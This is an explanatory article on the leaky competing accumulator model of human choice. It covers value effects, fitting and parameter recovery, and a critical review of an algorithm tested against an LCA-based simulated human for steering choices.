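Pirrone and colleagues reanalysed 40 datasets in which people chose between two options at their own pace. They estimated the effect of overall value separately from the effect of the difference between the options, and combined the estimates. An increase of one standard deviation in overall value shortened reaction times by about 3.4 percent. The effect was clear for preferences, brightness and abstract images with learned values, but almost absent for tasks with numbers.

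Across all the datasets, increasing overall value had no significant effect on accuracy. The best estimate is that the increase would lower an accuracy of 80 percent to about 79.4 percent. The exception was brightness tasks, where the same increase would lower accuracy from 80 to about 76 percent. Accuracy fell in six of the seven brightness datasets.

The lack of a consistent effect does not mean there was no effect. Among the 21 datasets on preferences, accuracy rose significantly in five and fell significantly in at least two. Pirrone and colleagues point out that several of the studies did not ensure that a given difference in value was equally hard to detect at high and low overall values, so some of these differences may come from the measurements. But the results are awkward for any theory that ties faster choices to a change in accuracy in one direction.

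The simplest LCA's prediction holds for brightness judgments, which are closest to the tasks Usher and McClelland built the model for, but fails as a general rule for preferences. Drift-diffusion with constant noise and bounds has the opposite problem. It correctly predicts that accuracy won't change when the difference between the options stays the same, but wrongly predicts that speed won't change either.

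Pirrone and colleagues tried to defend the LCA with simulations. They kept the difference between the two inputs at 2 while raising their sum. Over a wide range of parameter values, a higher sum generally lowered accuracy. But when they combined leak and inhibition with a threshold that fell during the trial, a higher sum could raise accuracy while still making responses faster. The threshold fell at the same rate whatever the inputs, so the rise in accuracy did not require more caution when the sum was higher.

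A likely reason is that a steeply falling threshold ends most decisions at about the same moment, much as a cue would. Strong pairs then lose less accuracy to early responses. Weak pairs remain at a disadvantage because their accumulators stay close to zero, where the floor discards part of the evidence.

Pirrone and colleagues call this explanation preliminary. The LCA can predict either a rise or a fall in accuracy, so it doesn't predict which will occur until someone specifies how fast the threshold falls. To test the explanation, researchers would need to estimate that rate from one set of trials and use it to predict the effect of overall value in another. The rival models make different predictions about this effect, but a flexible enough version of the LCA can reproduce the predictions of several of them.

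### Signs of control that may come from the wrong model

Mimicry is a more serious problem when researchers treat a fitted parameter as evidence of something a person did. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) examines such a case. In 2020, Vassena and colleagues had asked 22 people to choose between two pairs of abstract images within 750 milliseconds. Each image was worth between 10 and 80 cents. Participants received the value of one image from the pair they chose, or nothing for that trial if they missed the deadline.

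Vassena and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model with separate thresholds for easy and hard choices and found a lower threshold for the hard ones. They took this as a sign of cognitive control, arguing that people deliberately settled for less evidence when the values were close in order to respond in time.

This explanation seems odd, because a person who lowers the threshold because two options are close in value must already have compared them. If they know the values that well, it's not clear why they need to control the decision at all.

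Ritz and colleagues got the same lower threshold when they repeated the analysis. But the model predicted reaction times that were far more skewed than the real ones, a failure that average times and accuracy alone might well have hidden. They then showed that the lower threshold could have other explanations. One is that the threshold falls over time on every trial. Hard choices take longer, so they tend to end when the threshold is lower. A model with one constant threshold for easy choices and another for hard ones will therefore fit a lower threshold to the hard ones.

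The LCA provides another explanation. Because the lead an accumulator needs depends partly on the total input, different values can change that lead even when the person's threshold follows the same course on every trial. When a diffusion model without this mechanism is fitted to the data, the change may appear as a change in threshold. Ritz and colleagues tested for such errors by fitting diffusion models to about 10,000 trials simulated with the LCA, using settings that involved no control.

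Ritz and colleagues also compared how well the models fitted the human data. Their LCA had eight parameters, and only the inputs depended on the values of the images. The best diffusion model had 14, including some that let the threshold and its rate of fall depend on those values. For the best simulation from each model, the LCA's BIC was lower by 104, and a difference of 10 counts as very strong evidence. With roughly 3,500 trials, the BIC penalty for six extra parameters is 49, so nearly half of the LCA's advantage comes from having fewer parameters and the rest from a closer fit.

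The models predict somewhat different reaction times in this task, so one could fit the data better than the other. The dispute that matters most to psychologists is about interpretation, specifically whether people adjust their threshold to each choice. Ritz and colleagues claim only that the LCA is sufficient to explain the choices without such adjustments. They fitted it to the pooled data of one group of 22 people, after removing the differences between individuals' average speeds. Their LCA also had a threshold that fell over time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the model's success was due to leak and inhibition.

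## Can the model's parameters be estimated from a person's choices?

The parameters can be estimated in principle, but leak and inhibition are hard to tell apart with the number of trials that most experiments collect. Different combinations of leak, inhibition and input produce almost the same choices and reaction times, so an LCA can fit a person's data closely even when its parameter values are wrong. More trials help, and so does changing the evidence during a trial.

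### Why fitting the model takes simulation

To fit a model, a researcher needs its likelihood, the probability of the observed choices and reaction times given a set of parameter values. The drift-diffusion model and the LBA have formulas for this, but the LCA does not. The chance that accumulator 1 reaches the threshold in the next moment depends on the current levels of both accumulators, and each level depends on the whole history of the other. *Modified leaky competing accumulator model of decision making with multiple alternatives* notes that researchers can fit the LCA only by simulating it.

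Researchers first fitted such models by adjusting the parameters by hand, by searching a small grid of values, or by minimising the mismatch between simulated and real summary statistics. Evans describes a more recent method, probability density approximation, which uses every reaction time:

1. Pick starting values for the parameters.
2. Simulate a large number of trials with these values, for example 10,000.
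3. Separate the simulated trials by the option chosen, and turn the reaction times for each option into a smooth curve. The height of the curve estimates how likely that choice is at each moment.
4. For each of the person's real trials, find the height of the matching curve at the person's reaction time. Add up the logarithms of these heights to get a score.
5. Change the parameters and repeat from step 2, favouring changes that raise the score.

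Suppose 450 of the 10,000 simulated trials end in a correct response between 0.50 and 0.52 seconds. The estimated density there is 450 / (10,000 × 0.02), or 2.25 per second, so a real correct response at 0.51 seconds adds ln 2.25 = 0.81 to the score. If other parameter values produce 150 such trials, the density is 0.75 per second and the same response adds ln 0.75 = −0.29. The first set of values makes this response three times as likely.

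The score is a little random, because another 10,000 simulated trials might put 430 or 470 responses in that interval. For rare responses, such as very slow errors, the interval may contain only a few simulated trials, and the estimate can easily be off by half. Simulating more trials reduces this error but takes longer. Evans's fastest LCA program simulates 10,000 trials in 0.06 seconds, so trying 100,000 sets of values with 10,000 trials each takes 1.7 hours for one person and one stimulus strength. Ordinary code in the programming language R took 0.86 seconds per 10,000 trials in Evans's measurements, so the same search would take about a day.

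Turner, Sederberg and McClelland (2014), in *Bayesian analysis of simulation-based models*, used probability density approximation to compare the LCA with a feed-forward inhibition model. They scored the models with several standard measures, but the results differed between measures, so a better way of calculating the likelihood was not enough to determine which model was better.

### Checking whether the right values come back

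A close fit doesn't show that the parameter values are right, so researchers run a parameter-recovery test. They choose values, simulate data with them, fit the model to the simulated data as if it came from a person, and compare the estimates with the original values.

Murrow and Holmes, in *A parameter recovery assessment of a wide class of evidence accumulation models*, give an example of how a model can fit data well with inaccurate parameter values. They simulated 1,000 trials from a diffusion model with a changing threshold, then fitted the same model to those trials. The fitted values had a log-likelihood of −245.1, compared with −250.0 for the values that generated the data. The best fit can always match or beat the true values because it also adapts to random variation in the sample. Across 1,000 such tests, the fits recovered the threshold's course over time quite well, but could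 not recover the individual parameters describing it.

In *Parameter recovery for the Leaky Competing Accumulator model*, Miletić, Turner and colleagues (2017) tested several fitting routines on simulated LCA data and found it extremely difficult to recover the parameter values used to generate it. They attribute this to the lack of a likelihood formula and to strong trade-offs between the input, the leak and the inhibition, so an error in one can make up for an error in another.

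They recommend collecting very large amounts of data, restricting the possible parameter values, and using the search method DE-MCMC. This method keeps many sets of parameter values and proposes a change to one set by adding the difference between two others. If leak and inhibition can rise together without harming the fit, the sets will come to differ in that way, and the proposed changes will tend to raise or lower both together. The search then explores the whole range of plausible combinations instead of getting stuck at one.

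### Why leak and inhibition are hard to separate

In a response-signal task, the model's choice depends on which accumulator is ahead. Without the floor at zero, the lead depends on leak (k) and inhibition (β) only through the net leak, λ = k − β. A simulated person with a leak of 13 and an inhibition of 7 therefore makes each choice with the same probability as one with a leak of 23 and an inhibition of 17. This holds at every viewing time, even if the evidence changes during the trial, so their choices can't distinguish them, however many trials they complete.

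With steady evidence, the choices may not even reveal the sign of the net leak, as Gao and colleagues found.

Reaction times from a free-response task carry more information, because they also depend on the sum of the two totals, and therefore on k + β. But a change in the inputs can hide most of this effect. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.3, leak and inhibition are both 10, the inputs are 4.41 and 3, and the noise-free decision time is 0.171 seconds. Doubling leak and inhibition to 20 and raising the inputs to 8.12 and 6.71 keeps the difference between the inputs at 1.41, the net leak at zero, and the level where the sum settles at 0.37. The decision time falls only to 0.163 seconds.

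A non-decision time 8 milliseconds longer would cancel even this difference. The shape of the reaction-time distribution would still change slightly, because the sum settles twice as fast and fluctuates less. This change in shape is the main evidence in such data that leak and inhibition are 10 and not 20, and a researcher needs a great many trials to measure it.

### What a better experiment can do

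Murrow and Holmes measured how much an experiment's design helps in estimating parameters. They used a simpler model with a single leaky total, whose leak corresponds to the LCA's net leak. They drew true leak values between 1 and 10 per second and simulated 1,000 trials for each of 1,000 sets of parameters. The simulations varied in whether the evidence stayed constant or reversed direction partway through the trial, and in whether they used one strength of evidence or two.

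The table shows how well the estimated leak matched the true leak. An R² of 1 means the estimates matched exactly, and an R² of 0 means they were no better than guessing the average leak every time.

| Evidence during a trial | One strength | Two strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Reverses partway | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Fits to trials with constant evidence recovered the drift rate and the non-decision time almost perfectly but gave almost no information about the leak. Reversing the evidence during a trial helps because the leak determines how quickly the earlier evidence loses its influence. The reversal has to come before the decision, so Murrow and Holmes placed it within the middle half of the reaction times.

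An R² of 0.47 still means a typical error of about 1.9 per second if the true leaks are spread evenly between 1 and 10. With 10,000 trials, the R² for a reversal and one strength of evidence rose to 0.95, or a typical error of about 0.6. With 500 trials it was −0.48, which is worse than guessing the average. By comparison, the plain drift-diffusion model's parameters all had an R² of at least 0.87 with only 100 trials.

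These figures are probably optimistic for the LCA. They concern one leak parameter, but fitting the LCA requires estimating leak and inhibition separately and usually means using an approximate likelihood too.

### Running the simulations in advance

Most fitting programs discard their simulations, so the next researcher has to run them again. In *Prepaid parameter estimation without likelihoods*, Mestdagh, Verdonck and colleagues (2018) proposed simulating a model once across its whole range of parameters and storing the results for everyone to use. To fit a person's data, a program finds the stored distributions that most resemble the data. It can then interpolate between those distributions to estimate the parameters more precisely.

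For an experiment with four levels of difficulty, their two-option LCA has nine parameters, far too many for a complete grid of simulations. However, the non-decision time only shifts the reaction times, and another parameter only stretches or compresses them, so neither requires new simulations. The grid then needed only three dimensions (overall input, leak and inhibition), with 50 levels of difficulty stored at each point. Building it took less than a day on a graphics card. After that, a basic estimate took about a second, and interpolation added a couple of minutes.

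Mestdagh and colleagues recovered the parameters much better than Miletić and colleagues had, and found no evidence that the two-option LCA is fundamentally impossible to identify. The two results can be reconciled, because Miletić and colleagues had studied a version with three options, using a method too slow for very large samples. Mestdagh and colleagues could test huge samples, and their errors kept shrinking as the samples grew. The data therefore contain the information needed to separate leak from inhibition, at least when four levels of difficulty share the same leak, inhibition, threshold and total input. An ordinary experiment may still provide too little of that information. Mestdagh and colleagues consider 1,200 trials a typical size, and say that better recovery than they achieved at that size requires more data.

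The limits set on the parameters also affect recovery. The grid started from the range Miletić and colleagues used, with leak and inhibition each between 1 and 8 per second, though a time-scaling parameter then extended it. Narrow limits improve recovery in a simulation because the true values always lie inside them, but a real person's values may not. The fits to six people by Tsetsos and colleagues, converted to the same units, gave leaks from 0.5 to 139 per second and inhibition from about 5 to 193. Many of those estimates are probably poor, but they offer little support for any particular limit.

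### Neural networks as estimators

A neural network can replace the stored grid. Researchers simulate the model with many parameter values and train the network to estimate the likelihood of any choice and reaction time. The trained network then supplies the score in step 4 without new simulations. Software for fitting decision models increasingly includes such networks, but researchers are still working out how they compare with older methods. A talk in the July 2026 conference session *Deep Learning for Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2026) compared them with density curves like those in step 3, using simulated data from three models, including two kinds of race model.

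If two sets of parameters predict nearly the same behaviour, they will fit the data about equally well, however fast or accurate the likelihood calculation is. In a 2025 conference poster, *Measuring Inhibition Using Evidence Accumulation Models*, Wang therefore combined a neural estimator with a simpler model. Wang found that removing the leak from the LCA allowed the fits to recover inhibition. The reduced model also predicted behaviour accurately in brightness tasks with two and four options, and in tasks where one feature of the display conflicts with another.

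But fixing the leak at zero is a strong assumption about people. The net leak is then −β, which is negative whenever there is any inhibition, so the reduced model can give more weight to early evidence but can't give more weight to late evidence, as two of the six people in the letter task did. If a person's memory for the evidence does leak, the estimate of inhibition will also be wrong, however precisely the network calculates it.

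### When a simulated person can match a real one

Some studies don't need accurate parameters. Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, fitted an adapted LCA to the pooled choices of 21 people who judged moving dots with and without a deadline. They wanted to know whether a change in the responsiveness of the whole network could produce the effects of the deadline, and found that it could. The model still fitted the data reasonably well when they forced its accumulators to have a very short memory, so the fits provided little information about how long people retained the evidence. They left the LCA out of their formal model comparison because they considered it under-constrained.

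A program meant to stand in for a particular person needs that person's own choices and reaction times, collected with several strengths of evidence and with reversals at different moments. Each of the 21 people in the deadline experiment completed 1,440 trials in one session. At that rate, 10,000 trials would take seven sessions. A few dedicated participants can manage this (three in the 2012 dot experiments each completed over 20,000 trials), but it's impractical for a large sample.

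Without such data, the parameters are assumptions, whether the researcher borrows them from another study or chooses them, as in the machine experiment in the next sections. The simulation can still be useful if its result barely changes across the combinations of leak and inhibition that fit human data about equally well. If the result depends on the sign of the net leak, the researcher has to measure that sign in the person being modeled.

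Researchers also need to check the fitted parameters, which they can do by fitting the model to some of a person's trials and using it to predict the person's choices in the others. Those other trials should preferably include a kind that the fit did not use. For example, a researcher could fit the model only to trials with steady evidence, then predict what the person does when the evidence reverses.

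## How was the model used as a simulated human to test a learning machine?

In *Modeling and Optimization of Human-Machine Interaction Processes via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Zheng and de Veciana (2019) used the LCA in place of a person to test a machine that learns to influence choices. Both were electrical and computer engineers at the University of Texas at Austin, and they were mainly interested in the machine. They treated the LCA as an established model of human decisions, chose its parameters themselves and collected no human data. Their algorithm did well in both tests, but the tests were easier than the paper suggests.

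### A machine and a person who take turns

One use Zheng and de Veciana have in mind is interactive advertising. A search engine shows an advertisement, the user responds, and the engine picks the next one. At each step the machine acts first and the person then chooses. A reward function gives each sequence of choices a number based on its value to the machine's owner.

Many standard methods for such problems assume that the person's next choice depends only on the current situation. But people remember, so a choice at the tenth step may depend on everything that has happened since the first. There are too many possible histories for the machine to learn a separate response to each. If the machine and the person each have three options, 20 steps can produce 9^20 histories, or about 12 billion billion.

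If the machine soon settles on whatever has worked best so far, it can't learn how the person would have responded to anything else. A completely predictable machine is also vulnerable to errors in its understanding of the person, and Zheng and de Veciana suspect that people would find it boring. They therefore wanted the machine to keep acting somewhat randomly even after it had learned what works.

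### How the algorithm works

Their algorithm is called AREA, for alternating reward-entropy ascent. It switches back and forth between modelling the person and improving the machine's policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each machine action at each step. It works as follows:

1. Let the machine act at random and record a number of complete interactions.
2. Calculate the averages of a few chosen features, such as how often the person picks the option that the machine has just shown.
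3. Fit the model of the person that matches these averages and is otherwise as random as possible.
4. Find the policy that does best against this model, counting both reward and randomness.
5. Record more interactions under the new policy and return to step 2.

The algorithm has to repeat because the averages depend on the policy the machine was using when it recorded them. A person who has seen option 1 a third of the time may respond to it differently from a person who has hardly seen it. Zheng and de Veciana look for a point where the best policy against the fitted model is the same policy that produced the data the model was fitted to.

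The measure of randomness in steps 3 and 4 is entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the choice that occurs. Entropy is zero when the choice is certain and highest when all options are equally likely (1.10 for three options).

Suppose the only recorded fact is that a person with three options picks the one just shown 60 percent of the time. Many models match this average. One gives the other two options 20 percent each, and another gives them 40 percent and zero. Step 3 chooses the even split because its entropy is higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.67. Nothing in the data favours either of the remaining options, so the model with the most entropy gives them equal probability.

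An interaction needs a version of entropy that respects the order of events. The machine's tenth action may depend on the person's third choice, so a model that used the tenth action to predict the third choice would be using the future to explain the past. Brian Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey had developed a method that avoids this, called maximum causal entropy. It builds the probability of the person's whole sequence from one factor per step:

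P(h ‖ m) = P(h1 | m1) × P(h2 | h1, m1, m2) × …

Here h is the sequence of the person's choices and m is the sequence of the machine's actions. Each factor depends only on what has already happened, and the double bar marks this restriction. Step 3 then solves the following problem:

choose P to maximise E[−ln P(h ‖ m)], subject to E[f(h, m)] = c for every feature f.

E is the average over interactions between the modelled person and the machine, and c is the recorded average of the feature. Ziebart and colleagues proved that the solution also has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by the average of −ln p, when the real person may behave in any way consistent with the recorded averages.

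Step 4 has a similar form, with Q as the machine's policy and r as the reward:

choose Q to maximise E[−ln Q(m ‖ h)] + γ E[r(h, m)].

The first term is the entropy of the machine's actions. γ sets the weight of reward relative to entropy.

A larger γ makes the machine favor actions with higher average reward more strongly, as a one-step example shows. Suppose there are three options and the machine earns a point whenever the person avoids option 1. The fitted person picks the option shown half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so showing option 1 earns 0.5 points on average and showing either of the others earns 0.75. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(γ × average reward). With γ at 1, the machine shows option 1 on 28 percent of occasions. With γ at 4, it shows option 1 on 16 percent of occasions and each of the others on 42 percent. With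 γ at 20, it shows option 1 on only 0.3 percent.

Zheng and de Veciana prove that, with an extra constraint in step 3, the combined score of entropy and reward never falls from one round to the next. Since the score can't grow without limit, it must settle. It need not settle at the best possible value, however. For rewards and features like those in their tests, they prove that the shortfall is at most

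γ² × (number of options)^(2T) × largest reward,

where T is the number of steps. With γ at 4, three options and 20 steps, this limit is at least 2 × 10^20, while the score itself can't exceed 86 with the reward described below. The theorem is therefore no help in judging how good the policy is, and the case for AREA rests on its performance in the tests.

### The simulated human

The person in both tests is a version of the LCA that moves in whole steps, with one accumulator for each option. At every step the program updates each total as follows:

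new total = old total − 0.1 × old total − 0.2 × (sum of the other totals) + 0.4 if the machine shows this option + noise.

The leak is 0.1, the inhibition is 0.2 and the input, which the paper calls ρ, is 0.4. The noise has a variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3. As in the standard model, the totals start at zero and can never go negative. At each step, the simulated human picks the option with the largest total.

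Suppose the totals for three options are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the machine shows option 2. Before noise, the first total falls to 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.41. The second rises to 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.48. The third would drop to −0.14, so it stays at zero. The simulated human would switch from option 1 to option 2, though noise could easily reverse the new lead of 0.07.

This version differs considerably from the laboratory one. It has no threshold, so it produces no reaction times, and the simulated human has to respond at every step, as in a response-signal task with a cue each time. The totals also carry over from one choice to the next, through 20 or 30 choices. In the experiments described earlier, each trial was a separate decision that began afresh, usually within a few seconds of the last. The paper does not specify how long a step lasts. Only the machine's actions and the noise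 feed the totals, so choosing an option does not make the simulated human more likely to choose it again.

Zheng and de Veciana give no reason for the four values. Inhibition is twice as strong as leak, so the simulated person gives more weight to early evidence. The next section covers how much that matters.

Anyone repeating the experiment has to decide when to update the totals. As printed, the equations add the option shown at step t to the totals for step t + 1, but the simulated human's choice at step t uses the totals for step t. The machine's action therefore cannot affect the choice that immediately follows it. Yet the features in both tests compare each action with the choice at the same step. If the machine picked its actions independently of the past, these features would show no influence, and AREA would have only sampling noise to learn from. The program presumably updated the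 totals before the simulated human chose, as the rest of the paper assumes.

### Six options and thirty steps

Most of the LCA's mathematics and much of the human evidence concern choices between two options, but neither test used such a choice. In one test, the machine and the simulated human each had six options, an interaction lasted 30 steps, and γ was 2.

Zheng and de Veciana describe the goal as getting the simulated human to choose option 1 only at steps 5, 10, 15 and so on, and some other option in between. They gave the algorithm three features to match:

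- the reward itself
- the number of times the simulated human picked the option that the machine had shown
- the same count with a weight of 1 at every fifth step and 0.25 at the others

The theory assumes that the recorded averages are exact, but averages from a limited number of interactions are not. To see how AREA performs with small samples, Zheng and de Veciana varied the number of interactions recorded in each round and plotted the combined score of entropy and reward. The score settled almost immediately, though it varied visibly from round to round with samples of 100 interactions or fewer.

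The quick convergence is less impressive than it sounds, because the score had little room to rise. The reward, as printed, gives the machine one point at each of the 24 steps that are not multiples of five if the simulated human avoids option 1. With a machine that acts at random, the simulated human avoids option 1 five times out of six, so the machine gets 20 of the 24 points on average. Its entropy is also the highest possible, at 30 × ln 6, or 53.8. The random machine therefore scores 53.8 + 2 × 20 = 93.8. No machine could score more than 53.8 + 2 × 24 = 101.8, so AREA could not have beaten the random score by as much as 9 percent.

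### Three options, twenty steps and a rival

The other test compared AREA with Q-learning, a standard method that learns from reward without modeling the person. Zheng and de Veciana reduced the task to three options and 20 steps so that the Q-learning table of values would fit in memory. They kept the same kind of reward and features, and raised γ to 4 to emphasize reward more.

Q-learning keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. A situation consists of the step number, the machine's last action and the person's last choice. After every step, the machine moves its estimate for that situation and action a tenth of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus 0.8 times the highest estimate for the next situation. It picks its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(10 × estimate), which strongly favours the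 actions with the highest estimates.

Each machine had 100 interactions with the simulated human. AREA used them in ten rounds of ten, while Q-learning updated its estimates after every step. Zheng and de Veciana ran the comparison five times and plotted the averages with 90 percent confidence intervals. They report that AREA typically earned more reward than Q-learning and kept a higher entropy. They give these results only as a graph, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. A machine acting at random would earn an average of 10.7 of the 16 points available under the printed reward, with an entropy of 22.0.

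With so little data, one would expect AREA to have an advantage. The Q-learning machine had to learn about 500 estimates from 2,000 steps, or roughly four updates for each. After four updates, an estimate has moved only about a third of the way to a fixed target. AREA had to fit three numbers, one for each feature, and the third feature encoded in advance that every fifth step was special. Zheng and de Veciana found that giving Q-learning a longer memory made it worse, because it then had more estimates to learn from the same amount of data.

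The setting of 10 in the Q-learning formula also affects the comparison. A larger value makes the machine choose the actions with the highest estimated value more often, which usually brings more reward and less entropy once the estimates are reasonably accurate. According to the appendix, Zheng and de Veciana chose 10 so that Q-learning would earn an average reward comparable to AREA's after the 100 interactions. The reward at the end of the test is therefore partly a result of their tuning, and AREA's advantage in reward is stronger evidence of faster learning than of a lasting lead. The tuning makes the entropy comparison fairer, because the two machines earn similar rewards, but only AREA was built to seek entropy. It would have been more informative to compare AREA with a version of Q-learning that also rewards randomness, or with a simple hand-written rule such as "rarely show option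 1".

### A reward that doesn't pay for coming back

Zheng and de Veciana say that the challenge is to drive the simulated human away from option 1 and back to it periodically. The printed reward covers only half of this. At step t it is:

1 if t is not a multiple of five and the person does not choose option 1; otherwise 0.

At steps 5, 10, 15 and so on, the reward is zero whatever the person does. In the six-option test, a person who returns to option 1 at exactly these steps earns 24 points, the same as a person who never chooses it, so the machine does not increase the total by bringing the person back.

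This may be a misprint. Adding a point for choosing option 1 at every fifth step would give the reward that the text describes, and the program may have done this. If it used the printed version, the tests show only that the machine can steer the simulated human away from an option, which is much easier because the machine can do the same thing at every step that counts.

### A policy that takes no notice of the answers

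The other detail follows from a result in the paper's own appendix. Zheng and de Veciana call a feature decomposable if it is a sum of separate amounts, one for each step, where each amount depends only on what the machine and the person do at that step. The reward and both of the other features in the tests are of this kind. Their Lemma 3 shows that, when everything is decomposable, the policy from step 4 of the algorithm has no dependence on the past. The probability of each action at step t is proportional to

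exp(γ × average reward at step t if the machine takes this action).

Before the interaction begins, such a policy fixes how likely the machine is to show each option at each step, and nothing the simulated human does can change those probabilities. If the simulated human has chosen option 1 four times in a row, the machine's next action has the same probabilities as if they had never chosen it.

AREA's fitted model of the person has no memory either, although the LCA was included in the test to simulate a person with one. With these features, the fitted model predicts each choice from the step number and the option that the machine has just shown. It does not use earlier choices, which would be informative because someone who has just chosen option 1 probably still has a high total for it.

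With the printed reward, the timetable is simpler still. At every fifth step no action earns a reward, so the machine shows all the options equally often, including at the steps where it is supposed to call the person back. At the other steps the fitted model treats all the options except option 1 alike, so the machine shows those equally often and option 1 less often, with the same probabilities each time. In either test, AREA had to learn only one number, how often to show option 1 at the steps where actions can earn a reward.

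Correcting the reward would make option 1 more likely at every fifth step, but the policy would still depend only on the step number, and it would plan badly because the formula in Lemma 3 counts only the reward at the current step. To bring a person with a memory back to option 1 at step 5, it may help to start showing option 1 at step 4, at the risk of losing the point for that step. The machine would never risk a point at one step to gain one later. The Q-learning machine could in principle learn to do this, and could also respond to the person's last choice, but 100 interactions were too few for it to benefit much.

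This limitation comes from the features used in the tests and doesn't apply to AREA in general. Zheng and de Veciana also allow path-based features, each of which singles out one complete sequence of actions and choices. A policy based on these features can depend on the past, and the computation still grows manageably with the length of the interaction. But someone has to know in advance which of the billions of billions of sequences are worth singling out, and neither test included path-based features.

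The two tests are a reasonable check that AREA runs, converges and makes good use of a small sample. They provide little evidence about how well it handles long memory, the problem Zheng and de Veciana set out to solve.

### Few successors

There are few later experiments of this kind, and none seems to have used a full LCA, with both leak and inhibition, as the simulated human to test a learning machine.

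Road traffic research is a likely place to find such experiments, because engineers need simulated drivers and pedestrians to test automated vehicles. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that model road users' decisions as a gradual build-up of evidence. Nearly all of the models use a single running total, as drift-diffusion does, and at least seven include a leak. The review mentions accumulators that inhibit one another only as an idea for future work. It doesn't cover every relevant experiment, since it leaves out studies of how drivers and automated cars hand control to each other. According to the review, companies developing automated vehicles already use accumulation models as a benchmark for how quickly a human would react to a developing conflict.

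The driver model *Akkumula* (2025) is a little closer to the LCA. It runs several leaky accumulators in parallel, one for each feature the driver perceives, but its equation has no term for inhibition between them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also proposed training a machine on a psychological model before it interacts with real people, to spare users the long period in which it performs badly. They list evidence accumulation models among the suitable candidates, partly because these models can estimate hidden quantities such as a person's threshold. They chose other kinds of model for their own projects on exercise reminders and driver assistance.

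Zhang and colleagues also warn that a machine trained this way can only be as good as the model of the person used to train it. They add that the model may need extra assumptions if the machine changes how its users think, and they recommend using models that researchers have already checked against human behaviour.

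## How easily can a machine steer this simulated human?

The simulated human is easy to steer at the start of an interaction and much harder later. With two options and both totals at zero, it chooses the option the machine shows about 82 percent of the time. After the simulated human has seen one option for a long time, the machine has to show the other 14 times in a row to change the choice, ignoring noise. These figures come from applying the update rule in Zheng and de Veciana's paper to a choice between two options, assuming that the totals change before the simulated human chooses. The paper does not report them.

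### Reversing a settled preference

Each time the machine shows an option, it adds 0.4 to that option's total. If the machine shows option 1 over and over, option 1's total levels off at 0.4/0.1 = 4, where the 10 percent lost at each step equals the 0.4 added. Inhibition keeps option 2's total at zero.

The machine then switches to option 2. On the first push, option 2 gains 0.4 but loses 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to inhibition, so it stays at zero. It can't rise until option 1 falls below 2 and the inhibition no longer cancels the push. Until then, option 1 falls only through its own leak, and the fall takes seven pushes. Option 2 starts to rise on the eighth push and overtakes option 1 on the 14th.

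The table compares these original values with two alternatives. The balanced values are 0.15 for both leak and inhibition, and the swapped values are 0.2 for leak and 0.1 for inhibition. Each cell lists the total for option 1, then the total for option 2.

| Pushes for option 2 | Original (leak 0.1, inhibition 0.2) | Balanced (both 0.15) | Swapped (leak 0.2, inhibition 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00, 0 | 2.67, 0 | 2.00, 0 |
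| 1 | 3.60, 0 | 2.27, 0 | 1.60, 0.20 |
| 2 | 3.24, 0 | 1.93, 0.06 | 1.26, 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.92, 0 | 1.63, 0.16 | 0.97, 0.59 |
| 4 | 2.62, 0 | 1.36, 0.29 | **0.72, 0.78** |
| 5 | 2.36, 0 | 1.11, 0.45 | |
| 6 | 2.13, 0 | 0.88, 0.61 | |
| 7 | 1.91, 0 | **0.65, 0.79** | |
| 8 | 1.72, 0.02 | | |
| 10 | 1.38, 0.15 | | |
| 12 | 1.03, 0.40 | | |
| 13 | 0.85, 0.55 | | |
| 14 | **0.66, 0.72** | | |

While the floor at zero isn't affecting either total, option 1's lead follows a simple rule:

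new lead = (1 − leak + inhibition) × old lead − 0.4.

With the original values, the multiplier is 1.1, so the lead would grow by 10 percent at each step if the machine didn't push against it. With the balanced values it is 1, so each push reduces the lead by exactly 0.4. With the swapped values it is 0.9, so the lead would shrink even without a push.

The three cases also start from different leads, because a stronger leak makes option 1 level off at a lower value. If all three started with a lead of 2, the reversal would take 8, 6 and 4 pushes instead of 14, 7 and 4.

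A stronger push does not help. If the push were 0.8 instead of 0.4, every total in the table would double, including the one the machine has to overcome, so the counts would stay the same. They would also be the same with three or six options, because any option the machine never shows stays at zero. Bogacz and colleagues make the same point about the laboratory model, in which the floor makes the number of other options irrelevant when only two options receive input and noise.

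### The net leak is not enough to predict the result

With the original values, which have a net leak of −0.1 per step, a reversal takes 14 pushes. Other values with the same net leak require a different number, so the sign of the net leak alone doesn't explain the 14. The next table shows how many pushes a reversal takes for several combinations, again starting from a settled preference and without noise.

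| | Inhibition 0 | Inhibition 0.1 | Inhibition 0.2 | Inhibition 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leak 0.1** | 7 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| **Leak 0.2** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

With a leak of 0.2 and inhibition of 0.3, the net leak is still −0.1, but the reversal takes only 7 pushes, no more than for a simulated human with a leak of 0.1 and no inhibition.

Leak matters so much because it sets both how high the old option's total climbs and how quickly that total falls once the machine stops showing the option. At least half of the simulated human's resistance in the original setting therefore comes from its long memory, and would remain if its options did not compete.

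### What the floor and the noise change

The reversal is possible only because of the floor at zero. Without it, under the original values, pushes for option 2 could never shrink a lead of 4 for option 1, because 1.1 × 4 − 0.4 = 4. Eight pushes for option 1 at the start of an interaction would take its lead past 4, because option 2's total would become more and more negative. After that, no number of pushes for option 2 would change the choice unless noise intervened.

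With the floor, option 2's accumulator stays at zero however long the machine has been showing option 1, so much of the early evidence against option 2 has no lasting effect. Zhang describes a similar effect in the drift-diffusion model, where a boundary that discards evidence without ending the decision gives later evidence more weight. This extra weight can weaken or cancel the primacy that a negative net leak produces. The original simulated human has both a floor and a negative net leak, so it favours early evidence less than it would with the net leak alone.

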